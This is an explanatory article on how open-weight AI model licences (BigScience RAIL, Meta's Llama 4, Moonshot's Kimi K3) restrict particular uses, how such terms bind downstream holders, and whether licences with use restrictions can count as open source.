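# Field-of-use restrictions in open-weight model licences and the Sun–Apache dispute over the Java test kit

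## Model weights, licences and limits on use

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers usually publish these models under a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses, such as military work, unlicensed medical practice or training a competing model. A field-of-use restriction is a licence term that permits use only in certain fields or excludes certain fields. Patent owners were writing such terms for radio equipment before the Second World War. Developers have only recently applied them to model weights, and they face a difficulty that radio makers did not, because copying a model costs almost nothing and the developer may never learn of it.

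### What publication gives away

A language model turns a prompt into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In training, the developer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs serve the purpose. The weights therefore contain what the model has learned, and they can be stored and copied like any other files. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a large model released in July 2026 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes.

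A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can sell access through a website or a programming interface, monitor prompts and close the accounts of customers who misuse the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control over other people's copies. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences in a 2024 report. Anyone who holds a copy can change it, most often by fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data that takes far less money and skill than building a model. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a language the developer neglected, but it can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Holders run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital can process patient records without sending them to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot see what a fraudster does with another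 copy.

The developer cannot take the weights back either. Hugging Face, a large public repository for models, can delete a page, but people who already have the files can pass them on. The French developer Mistral AI first released its Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, deleting a page hinders casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot ensure that flaws are fixed, because each holder decides whether to install an update.

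How much control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights depends partly on where the model runs. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. It is easier to make a legal demand of a data centre's operator than of someone running a model on a laptop. Few people own a machine that could run Kimi K3. Willison counted seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and the developer can at least identify them.

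Developers can also limit use by technical means, though the better ones are applied before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that filtering harmful examples out of the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may weaken some useful abilities. For models already in circulation, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful ones to their origin as a research need, which suggests that nobody can yet do this reliably. A licence takes less effort, and the developer can word it to cover every later holder of the weights.

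Publishing weights does not by itself make a model open source. Most developers withhold the training code and data, and many add licence terms that open-source software does not have. Either practice can keep a model from being open source. BigScience, a research collaboration, released the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM but restricted how people could use them.

### Licence and contract

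Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive control over copying, adapting and distributing it. A patent gives control over making, using and selling an invention. A licence is the owner's permission to do something that copyright or a patent would otherwise forbid, and the recipient need not promise anything in return.

A limit in a licence can be a condition, which defines what the licence permits, or a covenant, which is a promise by the licensee. Breach of a condition can be infringement, while breach of a covenant is only breach of contract, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a landowner's sign lets walkers cross a field only by day, the daylight limit works like a condition. Anyone who crosses at night is trespassing, whether or not they agreed to anything, because the permission never covered the night. If the landowner instead lets a walker through on a promise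 to shut the gate, that promise works like a covenant. A walker who leaves the gate open has broken the promise but has not trespassed.

Model licences may be written as grants of permission or as contracts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence follows the older pattern of software licences and grants permission "subject to the following conditions". Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is worded as a contract, which a person accepts by clicking a button or just by using the files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters. An open-source licence is a one-sided grant and takes effect without anyone's assent. An acceptable-use policy needs the user's consent, or a legal doctrine that stands in for consent, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms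 behind a link the user had no reason to notice. Someone who gets the weights from a friend may not have seen any terms.

A licence presupposes a right, but no court has settled whether anyone owns copyright in model weights. Chae and colleagues think copyright is less likely to cover weights than program code, because it requires a human author. Meta grants permission under "intellectual property or other rights" without naming a specific right, and the Chinese company Tencent (2025) uses nearly the same phrase in the licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0. If no such right exists, people may copy the weights without permission, and the developer can rely only on the contract.

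Ordinary open-source licences do not limit what people may use the software for. Most of the familiar ones are permissive. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licensing practice, includes in this group MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, which let recipients use the work commercially and relicense it if they credit the source. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same open-source terms. *Unlocking the Weights*, an alert from the law firm Cooley, warns companies that this may conflict with keeping their source code secret. The GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft licence, also stops distributors from adding restrictions, so a developer who builds on code under that licence cannot add a ban on using it for surveillance.

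A minority of popular models come with limits on use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found permissive licences on 61.4% of them. Another 17.8% had custom licences with a built-in use policy, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the sample, came with a separate policy. These use-policy figures leave out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Qwen models carried permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0, but Alibaba published a usage policy elsewhere that the model pages did not mention. It is unclear whom that policy binds, since Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights without it.

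### Restrictions by field

Field-of-use restrictions come from patent licensing. A patent on an engine covers its use in any vehicle, and the owner may want different terms for different industries. The owner can therefore license a manufacturer to build the engine for trucks only. If that manufacturer puts the engine in a boat, it infringes the patent just as an unlicensed manufacturer would. The owner can still license a boatbuilder separately.

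The leading U.S. authority on field-of-use restrictions in patent licences is the Supreme Court's *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Elec. Co.* (1938). A group of patent owners had licensed a manufacturer to make amplifiers for home and amateur radio only. The manufacturer knowingly sold some for use in cinemas to a buyer that also knew of the limit. The Court held that a patent owner may limit a licensee to certain distinct fields of use, and that both the manufacturer and the buyer had infringed.

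In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices declined to say whether such a limit would bind someone who bought the device in the ordinary way, or whether a notice fixed to the device could impose one. Justice Black argued in dissent that a sale ends all of the patent owner's control over the article. A person who downloads weights with a licence file attached seems more like that ordinary buyer than like a manufacturer that negotiated its terms, though the comparison is loose because a free download is not a sale.

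### The limits in model licences

Developers who go beyond the permissive licences limit use in five main ways:

- They forbid listed kinds of conduct, such as generating hate speech or carrying out surveillance.
- They allow non-commercial use only, often through a Creative Commons licence, a standard form first meant for works other than software.
- They withhold the licence from companies above a size threshold, which Meta sets at 700 million monthly users for Llama 4 and Tencent at 100 million for HunyuanImage 3.0.
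- They ban the use of the model, or of its outputs, to improve anyone else's AI model.
- They confine the licence to a territory, as Tencent did by leaving out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

One licence can contain several of these limits. One Tencent licence contains every limit on the list except the non-commercial one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) sorts whole licences into classes, with non-commercial licences in one and the Llama and Gemma licences in another. That works for tracing how licences change from one model to the next, but it doesn't show when a licence combines several limits.

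In the strict sense, a field-of-use restriction limits what the user may do with the model, so bans on conduct qualify. A behavioural use clause is a field-of-use restriction defined by conduct instead of by market or device. The Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are built around such clauses. They grant broad rights subject to a list of forbidden uses. Some items on these lists, such as Tencent's ban on military purposes, mark off a field as plainly as "cinemas" did in 1938. Tencent's ban on defaming or harassing people is harder to apply, because it applies in every field and somebody has to judge each act.

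Non-commercial terms are also field-of-use restrictions, and they are the closest to the 1938 case, in which the patent owners had separated a commercial field from a private one. The field they exclude is very large. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* points out that nobody may use a model with non-commercial terms in a commercial application, even if the rest of the application has a permissive licence.

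A ban on training rival models bars use in a single field, AI development, so it also belongs in the strict group, although it protects the developer's market more obviously than it protects the public. In 2023, Meta forbade using Llama 2 to improve any other large language model. It allows this for Llama 4 if any resulting model the user distributes has a name beginning with "Llama".

Size thresholds resemble field-of-use restrictions, but they depend on who the user is rather than what the user does with the model. A company over Meta's limit may not use Llama 4 until Meta agrees, while a smaller company may use it for the same purposes without asking. The limit applies only to a company's size in the month before the model's release, so a company that grows past it later stays within the licence. Kimi K3's licence considers both size and line of business. Moonshot AI requires a separate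 agreement before any commercial use by businesses that host models for others and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Internal use is exempt. According to the blog Interconnected, this changes Moonshot's legal relationship with hosting companies around the world.

Territorial limits depend on where the use happens. US antitrust agencies treat them as separate from field-of-use restrictions. Their 2017 guidelines name the two side by side, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *DOJ/FTC Issue Final Revised Antitrust-Intellectual Property Licensing Guidelines*. A developer can lift a territorial limit without changing what users may do. Tencent removed its limit on the European Union for a later model, Hy3, and in *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, a user there, ilintar, thanked the company for listening.

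The strict restrictions raise two questions. The first is whether a licence that forbids some uses can count as open source, given that the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. Moonshot avoids this argument by calling Kimi K3 "open weight", as Willison noted with approval. The second is whether a developer can enforce the terms when it can neither see how the model is used nor recall the files.

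A dispute over the programming language Java from 2006 to 2011 bears on both. Sun Microsystems, and later its buyer Oracle, would license a compatibility test kit to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit publisher of open-source software, only with limits on where people could use the tested software. Apache refused and eventually retired its Java project. The dispute is a finished case of a field-of-use restriction conflicting with open-source rules, and there is a record of what gave the restriction its force.

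## How model licences forbid particular uses

A developer with a powerful model used to choose between publishing it without limits on its use and withholding it. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) proposed instead that developers publish models under licences forbidding the uses they consider harmful.

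### The case for behavioural clauses

Contractor and colleagues began by observing that AI models are versatile. Similar designs, trained on different images, can find tumours in a mammogram or recognise a face, so a model may be used for purposes far from those its developer had in mind. Technology companies had published ethical guidelines, but nobody could enforce them. Governments could pass enforceable laws, but only after long deliberation and often without much technical knowledge. A developer could use a licence immediately and tailor it to the known weaknesses of a particular model.

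*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an error-prone translation system that may be good enough for recreational use but dangerous for medical or legal documents. A legislature can hardly pass a law about one translation system, but its developer can prohibit using it for those documents with one sentence in the licence.

This is a good argument for telling careful users what a model is unfit for, but it is weaker against people who mean harm. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that the owner of the rights has to detect a breach and then bring a claim for breach of contract or infringement. They also thought control mattered most for models that are expensive to recreate, and cited a reported cost of more than $10 million for training GPT-3. When few such models existed, a user who could not accept one developer's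 terms had few alternatives. Now, someone who dislikes one list of forbidden uses can often pick a capable model that comes without a list. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, offers its V4-Pro model under the permissive MIT licence, according to Huxiu's article on Chinese developers' changing terms, *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026).

### What an OpenRAIL-M licence contains

BigScience (2022) adapted the licence of its model BLOOM into the BigScience Open RAIL-M License (the M stands for "model"), which any developer can attach to a model. According to the questions and answers published with the licence, "open" means that people may use and redistribute the material without paying royalties, provided the restrictions on use always apply. People disagree about whether that is enough to make a licence open source.

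The text begins much like a permissive software licence. Each contributor grants the user a free, worldwide and perpetual copyright licence to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model. Each also grants a patent licence, but only for patents that their own work on the model necessarily infringes. Both grants are "subject to the terms and conditions" of the licence, which include the restrictions on use. The restrictions apply to the weights and anything derived from them, but not to the accompanying source code.

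An attachment to the BigScience licence lists thirteen forbidden uses. Several depend on the user's purpose, such as spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others. Others depend on the result. A company that screens job applicants with the model breaks the terms if the screening discriminates against a legally protected group, even unintentionally. The licence also forbids harassing or disparaging people, impersonating them without consent, publishing machine-generated content without saying so, and fully automating decisions that damage someone's legal rights. It bans almost all use of the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, or to generate information for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum. The list does not specifically ban military use.

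Read literally, the ban on asylum work covers a charity that uses the model to help a refugee draft an application, as well as a police force that uses it to predict crime. The examples in the clause, such as predicting that someone will commit fraud, suggest that BigScience was thinking of the police force. BigCode, a related project that builds models for writing code, narrowed the wording in its own OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids medical advice only when someone intends it to replace a professional's, and in justice and asylum forbids only fully automated decisions. BigCode also added a ban on malware, an obvious risk with a coding model.

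The image generator Stable Diffusion appeared four days after the date on BigScience's licence. Its own licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is a near-copy of BigScience's but forbids eleven uses instead of thirteen. It omits the bans on impersonation and unlabelled machine-generated content, which is odd because fake photographs of real people are among the most likely misuses of an image generator.

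BigScience's wording leaves some doubt about whether the bans are conditions or covenants (promises). The right to distribute the model applies "provided that You meet the following conditions", which include passing the bans on, but the list of bans opens with "You agree not to use", which reads as a promise. BigCode tried to settle this by making compliance with its list "a condition to the grants" and adding that the document is also a contract. A court need not accept that label, but a developer using BigCode's text can more easily argue both infringement and breach of contract.

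The definition of a derivative covers modified copies and also new models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, a technique called distillation. The maker of such a model must apply the thirteen bans to it even if it contains none of the original weights. BigCode's definition is even broader because it doesn't require the new model to perform similarly.

BigScience claims no rights in the outputs, but forbids the user to use them in ways the licence prohibits. Without a right in the output, BigScience would have to rely on the user's promise to enforce this. If a user generates a defamatory article and a stranger reposts it, the stranger has made no promise to BigScience, though defamation law may still apply.

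The BigScience licence has no clause that terminates it when a user breaks its use restrictions. Its only termination clause ends the patent licence of someone who sues over patents in the model, and its copyright licence is irrevocable. A developer who discovers a forbidden use would have to argue that the licence never covered that use. BigCode dropped the word "irrevocable" but did not add termination for misuse.

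BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to modify its output through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Since a developer cannot reach downloaded copies, BigScience cannot exercise these rights over most people who hold the model. BigCode kept the right to restrict use remotely but removed the duty to update.

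In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, Mitchell (2023) wondered whether the drafters cared more about expressing ethical concern than about pursuing offenders, but acknowledged that the omissions might have been accidental. The missing termination clause fits that suspicion. The drafters were careful, however, about how the restrictions pass from one holder to the next.

### From the developer to the customer

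A pass-through clause requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Suppose a start-up downloads a model under the BigScience licence, fine-tunes it on medical text and publishes the new weights. A hosting company runs the fine-tuned model on its servers, and a clinic pays to send it questions about patients.

The start-up copies and adapts the weights, so it needs BigScience's permission if anyone owns rights in them. The licence allows fine-tuning, and training on medical text is not in itself giving medical advice. When the start-up publishes its version, it must supply a copy of the licence, mark the files it changed, keep the original notices and include the bans in its own terms as "an enforceable provision". It can choose its other terms freely. BigCode also lets a distributor replace its list of bans with a similar one that serves the same purpose,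 so the wording could differ a good deal from the original after several rounds of fine-tuning.

BigScience counts remote access to a model as distribution, even if the company hosting it gives nobody the model files. The company therefore has to put the bans on particular uses into its terms of service and require its customers to comply.

The clinic never copies the weights, so it probably needs no copyright licence. BigScience defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model in an application, but that definition cannot bind a clinic that has never agreed to it. In practice, the clinic's obligations come from its contract with the hosting company. If that contract includes the ban on medical advice, the hosting company can close the clinic's account, though it would lose a paying customer. If the contract omits the ban, the clinic has broken no promise, and BigScience's complaint is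 against the hosting company. A restriction therefore binds end users only if each business in the chain includes it in its contract with the next. Cooley advises companies that obtain a model through an intermediary to investigate its licensing history.

### Llama 4 and a policy on a website

Meta divides its terms for Llama 4 between two documents. The licence file contains the limit on very large companies, the naming rule for new models, the duty to display "Built with Llama", and the termination clause. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) lists the forbidden uses. Meta keeps this policy on its website and incorporates it into the licence by a link.

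The policy is longer than BigScience's list and stricter in several fields. Meta forbids military use, weapons development, spam, fake reviews, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. It also forbids circumventing safety measures or enabling functions that Meta disabled, which seems to cover fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. The policy is more lenient on medicine, where it forbids only unlicensed practice. The clinic in the example could probably have its doctors consult Llama 4, while the BigScience terms would rule that out.

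Meta requires distributors to pass on a copy of the Llama 4 licence, but does not tell them to write the bans into their own contracts. It treats anyone who uses any part of the model as having agreed to the terms directly with Meta. Users also promise not to "allow others to use" the model for a forbidden purpose, so a hosting company may be in breach because of what its customers do. Meta may end the agreement with anyone who breaks any term, and that person or company must then stop using the model and delete it. On paper this is a much stronger remedy than anything in the BigScience text, although Meta still has to learn of the breach.

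The division into two documents affects what Meta can change. A user can save the licence file with the weights, so that copy's wording won't change, but the policy is a web page, and Meta refers readers to the website for "the most recent copy". The licence neither ties the user to a dated version of the policy nor expressly lets Meta change the rules for people who already have the model. Someone who downloaded Llama 4 in 2025 could argue that only the policy in force at the time applies, and Meta could argue that the current one does.

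The copy of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* that accompanies the weights links to a policy on the Llama website, but the copy on Meta's developer site links to a page on that site instead. Two people with the same version of the licence may therefore have different addresses for the rules that bind them.

The licence grants its rights worldwide, but the policy also denies people living in the European Union and companies based there the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 model, meaning one that handles material such as images as well as text. A company in Paris that read only the licence would believe it had permission. The exclusion does not apply to end users of a product that contains such a model.

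### Kimi K3 and limits of scale

Moonshot AI has no list of forbidden uses for Kimi K3. Users must obey the law, and the other limits concern money and attribution. These terms are all in the licence file, so Moonshot cannot change them for existing copies by editing a web page.

The credit requirement dates from July 2025, when Moonshot AI added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name prominently. Willison points out that Moonshot called this a modified MIT licence but dropped the label for K3, whose licence kept the display rule and also required large hosting businesses to obtain a separate agreement.

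Moonshot counts a business as a host if it gives third parties access to a language model and meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A shopping app with a built-in assistant does not count, and neither does a service that only relays requests to models that others host, which seems to describe a marketplace such as OpenRouter. Once a host passes the $20 million threshold, it needs the agreement before *any* commercial use of K3. A large cloud provider would need the agreement to put K3 in its own photo app, even if it never offered the model to its hosting customers.

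The test counts the whole group's revenue, which leads to some odd results. Huxiu compares a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, with a cloud company that earns billions and has only just begun to offer K3. Only the cloud company needs an agreement. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and reports that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. But specialist firms can be much smaller. Huxiu puts the 2025 revenue of SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent seller of model output, at about $7.7 million.

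Moonshot appears to want a share of the hosts' income. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has talked to DigitalOcean, Microsoft and others about taking up to 30% of revenue, though by August 2026 no company accounts showed significant income from such deals. Moonshot can identify those hosts, but BigScience has no comparable way to find a clinic that asks its model for medical advice.

If the start-up in the earlier example had begun with K3, it could publish its medical version freely. The hosting company might need Moonshot's agreement. The clinic would have no special duty towards Moonshot, but the hosting company could add its own restrictions. Databricks, for example, offers Kimi models but forbids customers to use them or their outputs to build competing AI systems. Moonshot's public licence for K3 has no such ban, so a Databricks customer may have less freedom than someone who downloads the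 weights.

### How widely the clauses spread

McDuff and colleagues measured the use of behavioural clauses in January 2024. Of the 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face with a licence label, 41,700 (24.0%) used RAIL licences. Only Apache was more common, at 38.1%, while MIT had 17.5% and Creative Commons 7.5%. In September 2022 there had been 209 RAIL repositories, about 1% of the total. Another 3,566 repositories in the 2024 count used the Llama 2 licence, which also has behavioural clauses.

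These figures probably overstate how many developers chose the restrictions. Text-to-image models were the most common type under a behavioural licence, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and published the result had to keep the restrictions, and the simplest way was to keep the licence. The choice of licence for Stable Diffusion in August 2022 could therefore produce thousands of RAIL repositories. When McDuff and colleagues counted downloads instead of repositories, RAIL licences fell to fourth place. Chae and colleagues' later figures, from January 2026, cover only the 500 most-downloaded models, so comparing the two studies would not show whether RAIL's share has changed.

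McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four researchers and developers who had released projects under such licences, though four people cannot represent the field. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another avoided modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell one version from the next. McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and grouped them into 22 kinds. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but the other restrictions varied. The paper recommended standard clauses that developers could select to suit a particular model, with software to help assemble the licence.

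### How developers have changed their terms

Several prominent developers have since moved away from behavioural lists. Stable Diffusion was the best-known RAIL model, and Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) notes that its first version could run on ordinary home computers. Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) revised the RAIL text about three months later. By July 2024 the company had its own licence without the RAIL name, the Stability AI Community License (Stability AI, 2024). The terms for the original weights did not change, because the 2022 grant was irrevocable.

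DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence a month later. It has kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek raised the peak-hour price of its own hosted service by 350%, relying on its low costs to compete with other companies that host the same weights.

Meta changed course in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which has no acceptable use policy, size limit or naming rule. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals. That motive is commercial and does not imply that Meta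 changed its mind about misuse. Meta still offers the Llama models under the community licence and the use policy.

Commercial limits have become more common among Chinese developers, especially for their largest models. Alibaba set a revenue threshold for Qwen3.8-Max but kept Apache 2.0 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. MiniMax loosened its terms, from forbidding all commercial use of M2.7 to allowing commercial use of M3 below $20 million in revenue. Zhipu kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Huxiu, developers are adding limits because running freely downloadable models for others has become a large business, and they want part of the income. Huxiu sees the small open models as a way to attract users.

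Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence named after the new model, so a company that has studied the K3 terms still needs to check the new ones. Moonshot also tried to limit hacking misuse without relying on a licence. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights and that Moonshot says it reduced the model's hacking skills. Any such reduction applies to every copy, even if the person using it has never read the licence.

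## Whether a licence that forbids some uses can be open source

A licence that forbids some uses is not open source under the definitions that most software developers use. Some people argue that definitions made for software should not govern AI models, and a few kinds of clause are borderline.

### The definitions

The usual test for an open source licence is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences. The Initiative derived them from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. Criterion 6 forbids a licence from restricting anyone's use of the program "in a specific field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. Debian's guidelines contain the same two rules under the same numbers.

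In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Initiative explains that criterion 6 is mainly meant to stop "license traps" that keep open-source software out of commerce. The Initiative was evidently not thinking of face recognition or machine-written propaganda, but the rule covers any field, so a ban on surveillance violates it just as a ban on commercial use does.

Criterion 10 requires a licence to be technology-neutral, and the Initiative aimed it at licences that take effect only when someone clicks "I agree". This is a problem for a developer who writes a use restriction as a promise and so wants every recipient to click. The licence must also work for people who get the files through a channel with no button to click, and their agreement is the hardest to prove.

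The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, reaches the same result from a different principle. In *What is Free Software?*, it lists four freedoms, beginning with freedom 0, the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose". The Foundation already had three numbered freedoms by about 1990, and later put this one before them because it considered it more basic. Freedom 0 applies to any kind of person or organisation, and users need not tell the developer anything. People who pass the program on may not impose their own purposes on the next user, but a pass-through clause requires them to do so.

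The Foundation also considers a program nonfree if its developer can add restrictions retroactively. Meta keeps the Llama 4 use policy on a web page. If Meta is right that the current version binds existing users, this would be a problem even if the policy were very short.

Freedom 0 concerns permission, so a program can satisfy it and still be useless for some tasks. The Foundation gives the example of code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs. Users may still run the code, and they may change it to accept those inputs. By the same reasoning, a developer does not infringe freedom 0 by training a model to refuse requests for malware, or by removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A term that forbids users to undo the refusals, like the one in Meta's policy, does infringe it.

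The Apache Software Foundation turns these principles into a rule for its own projects. Its *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* sorts the licences of outside components into three categories. Projects may include components in Category A, whose terms resemble those of Apache's own licence, and components in Category B under certain conditions, but may not distribute anything in Category X. An acceptable licence must meet the Open Source Definition and must not, in practice, impose significant restrictions beyond those of the Apache licence. Apache wants to be a "universal donor", so that anyone can take its code without finding unexpected terms.

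The widely used JSON licence is essentially the MIT licence with an added line stating that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Apache allowed a Java library under this licence until November 2016, when it moved the licence to Category X because of that line. Under its policy, Apache objects to subjective limits that name nobody to judge them. In *Category X for AI?*, a 2023 talk that gave his own views and not Apache's, Burch listed questions that had taken up developers' time, such as who decides what is evil, who may object, and whether the answer changes with the country or the decade. The publishers resolved the problem in 2022 by placing the library in the public domain.

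An Apache project may rely on a Category X component only for optional features, and only if users obtain the component themselves. An Apache search engine could therefore offer a setting that connects it to a Llama model, but could not ship the model or require it for ordinary searches.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which kept the rule against restricting use. People must be able to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and the same requirements apply to a complete system and to weights alone. The Initiative requires "terms" that make the weights free, but left open whether those terms should be a licence, because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights.

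The AI definition also requires the code used to train the model and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so a permissive licence is not enough. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative reports that volunteers tested the definition on existing models. The research models Pythia and OLMo passed. Mistral AI's Mixtral failed although it has an Apache 2.0 licence, so it must have lacked some of the required components. BigScience's BLOOM and BigCode's StarCoder2 would probably pass if their developers changed the licence terms. The Initiative cautions that these results are not certifications, but they isolate the effect of the licence fairly well.

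### The verdicts on Llama and RAIL

In 2023 the Initiative asked Meta to stop describing Llama 2 as open source. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* gives two grounds: the licence limits commercial use by very large companies, and the use policy forbids certain purposes. The Initiative did not dispute that Meta might want to hold back competitors.

Meta continued to use the term "open source" for Llama 3. The Initiative responded in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the newer licences fail freedom 0 and criteria 5 and 6, and that Meta had added an exclusion for people in the European Union. The older rules for software were enough to conclude that the licences are not open source, without the AI definition.

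The Free Software Foundation reviewed the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025 and advised people not to use it. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), the Foundation complained that Meta uses the licence to claim powers that belong to elected lawmakers. In April 2026 it called RAIL licences "nonfree and unethical". Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes a further complaint, that these licences do not require developers to supply the training data, settings or source code that users need to control the model. MIT and Apache 2.0 do not require this either, yet the Foundation accepts both as free software licences. The complaint is therefore a stronger argument against calling RAIL licences "responsible" than against their restrictions.

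### Why the argument holds, and what it leaves open

Both organisations rely on an argument with two premises:

1. A licence is open source only if it permits anyone to use the work for any purpose.
2. A behavioural use clause withholds permission for some purposes.
3. Therefore a licence with a behavioural use clause is not open source.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject a premise. Most serious criticism concerns what open source ought to mean.

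Critics reasonably point out that the definitions date from a time when people shared programs, which usually do a fairly specific job. A trained model can do thousands of jobs for someone with no technical skill, including fraud that once required someone who could write well. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, a contribution to the Open Source Initiative's site, asks whether the movement should "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open". Its author had studied how openly licensed photographs ended up in datasets for training face recognition systems. The people who shared the photographs had given broad permission for their use, but some of the harm fell on the people pictured, who may not have given permission.

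Supporters also point out that the alternative may be no release at all. Responsible AI Licenses, the initiative behind RAIL, describes a moral dilemma for researchers whose work could do harm, and says this dilemma can hold back the spread of research. A researcher who would otherwise keep a model private might publish it with a few uses forbidden, and most users would be better off. This argument is weaker now than in 2022 because several developers publish capable models under MIT or Apache 2.0, but it still applies to a developer who would otherwise withhold the model.

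Defenders of the old rule reply that software was never as specialised as the critics suppose. An operating system runs hospitals and missile batteries. The Open Source Initiative notes that the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, came to be used in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets, and argues that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. It cites the Llama 2 policy's restrictions on regulated substances and critical infrastructure, where a ban could rule out valuable work. Meta's ban applies even to a water company that wants a model to help control its pumps, which is a good purpose.

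The argument from unpredictability is weaker against narrow bans than against badly drawn ones, though. It is hard to imagine any unexpected benefit from letting people use a model to produce sexual images of children. The Initiative would have to answer that criminal law already covers such cases, and that a rule allowing "only sensible bans" would need somebody to decide which bans are sensible.

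In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, argues against licence terms that restrict how a program is used. He says that a term against fraud is superfluous where fraud is a crime. He says that a term against torture would fail because developers enforce licences through the state's courts, and a state that tortures will find an excuse to ignore the licence. Decent people disagree about other activities. Stallman mentions a licence proposed by the animal rights group PETA that would forbid using a program to cause pain to animals with a spinal column, and says that he supports medical experiments on animals. He also opposes a ban on military use, because he isn't a pacifist.

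The torture example is not very representative, so it does not show that use restrictions achieve nothing. A state that tortures people is about the least likely user to obey a licence, while a start-up with investors and a legal department may well decide that a forbidden market is not worth the risk. Stallman's point about disagreement is better because it does not depend on whether the restrictions work. If they do, each developer can impose a contested moral view on strangers.

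He compares this to selling pens with conditions on what people may write. A RAIL supporter could reply that the developer was free to keep the model private, and that releasing it with a few restrictions takes less from the public than not releasing it at all. That seems right for a single model. The pen comparison becomes more persuasive once thousands of other products depend on a model, because their makers can no longer easily reject its terms.

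If the critics are right about the risks, a developer may be wise to restrict a model, but that does not make the restricted model open source. The Initiative takes roughly this position when it calls responsible development "a separate conversation" from its AI definition. A community can change the meaning of its own term, and drafting the AI definition was an opportunity to do so, but the definition kept the rule against restricting use.

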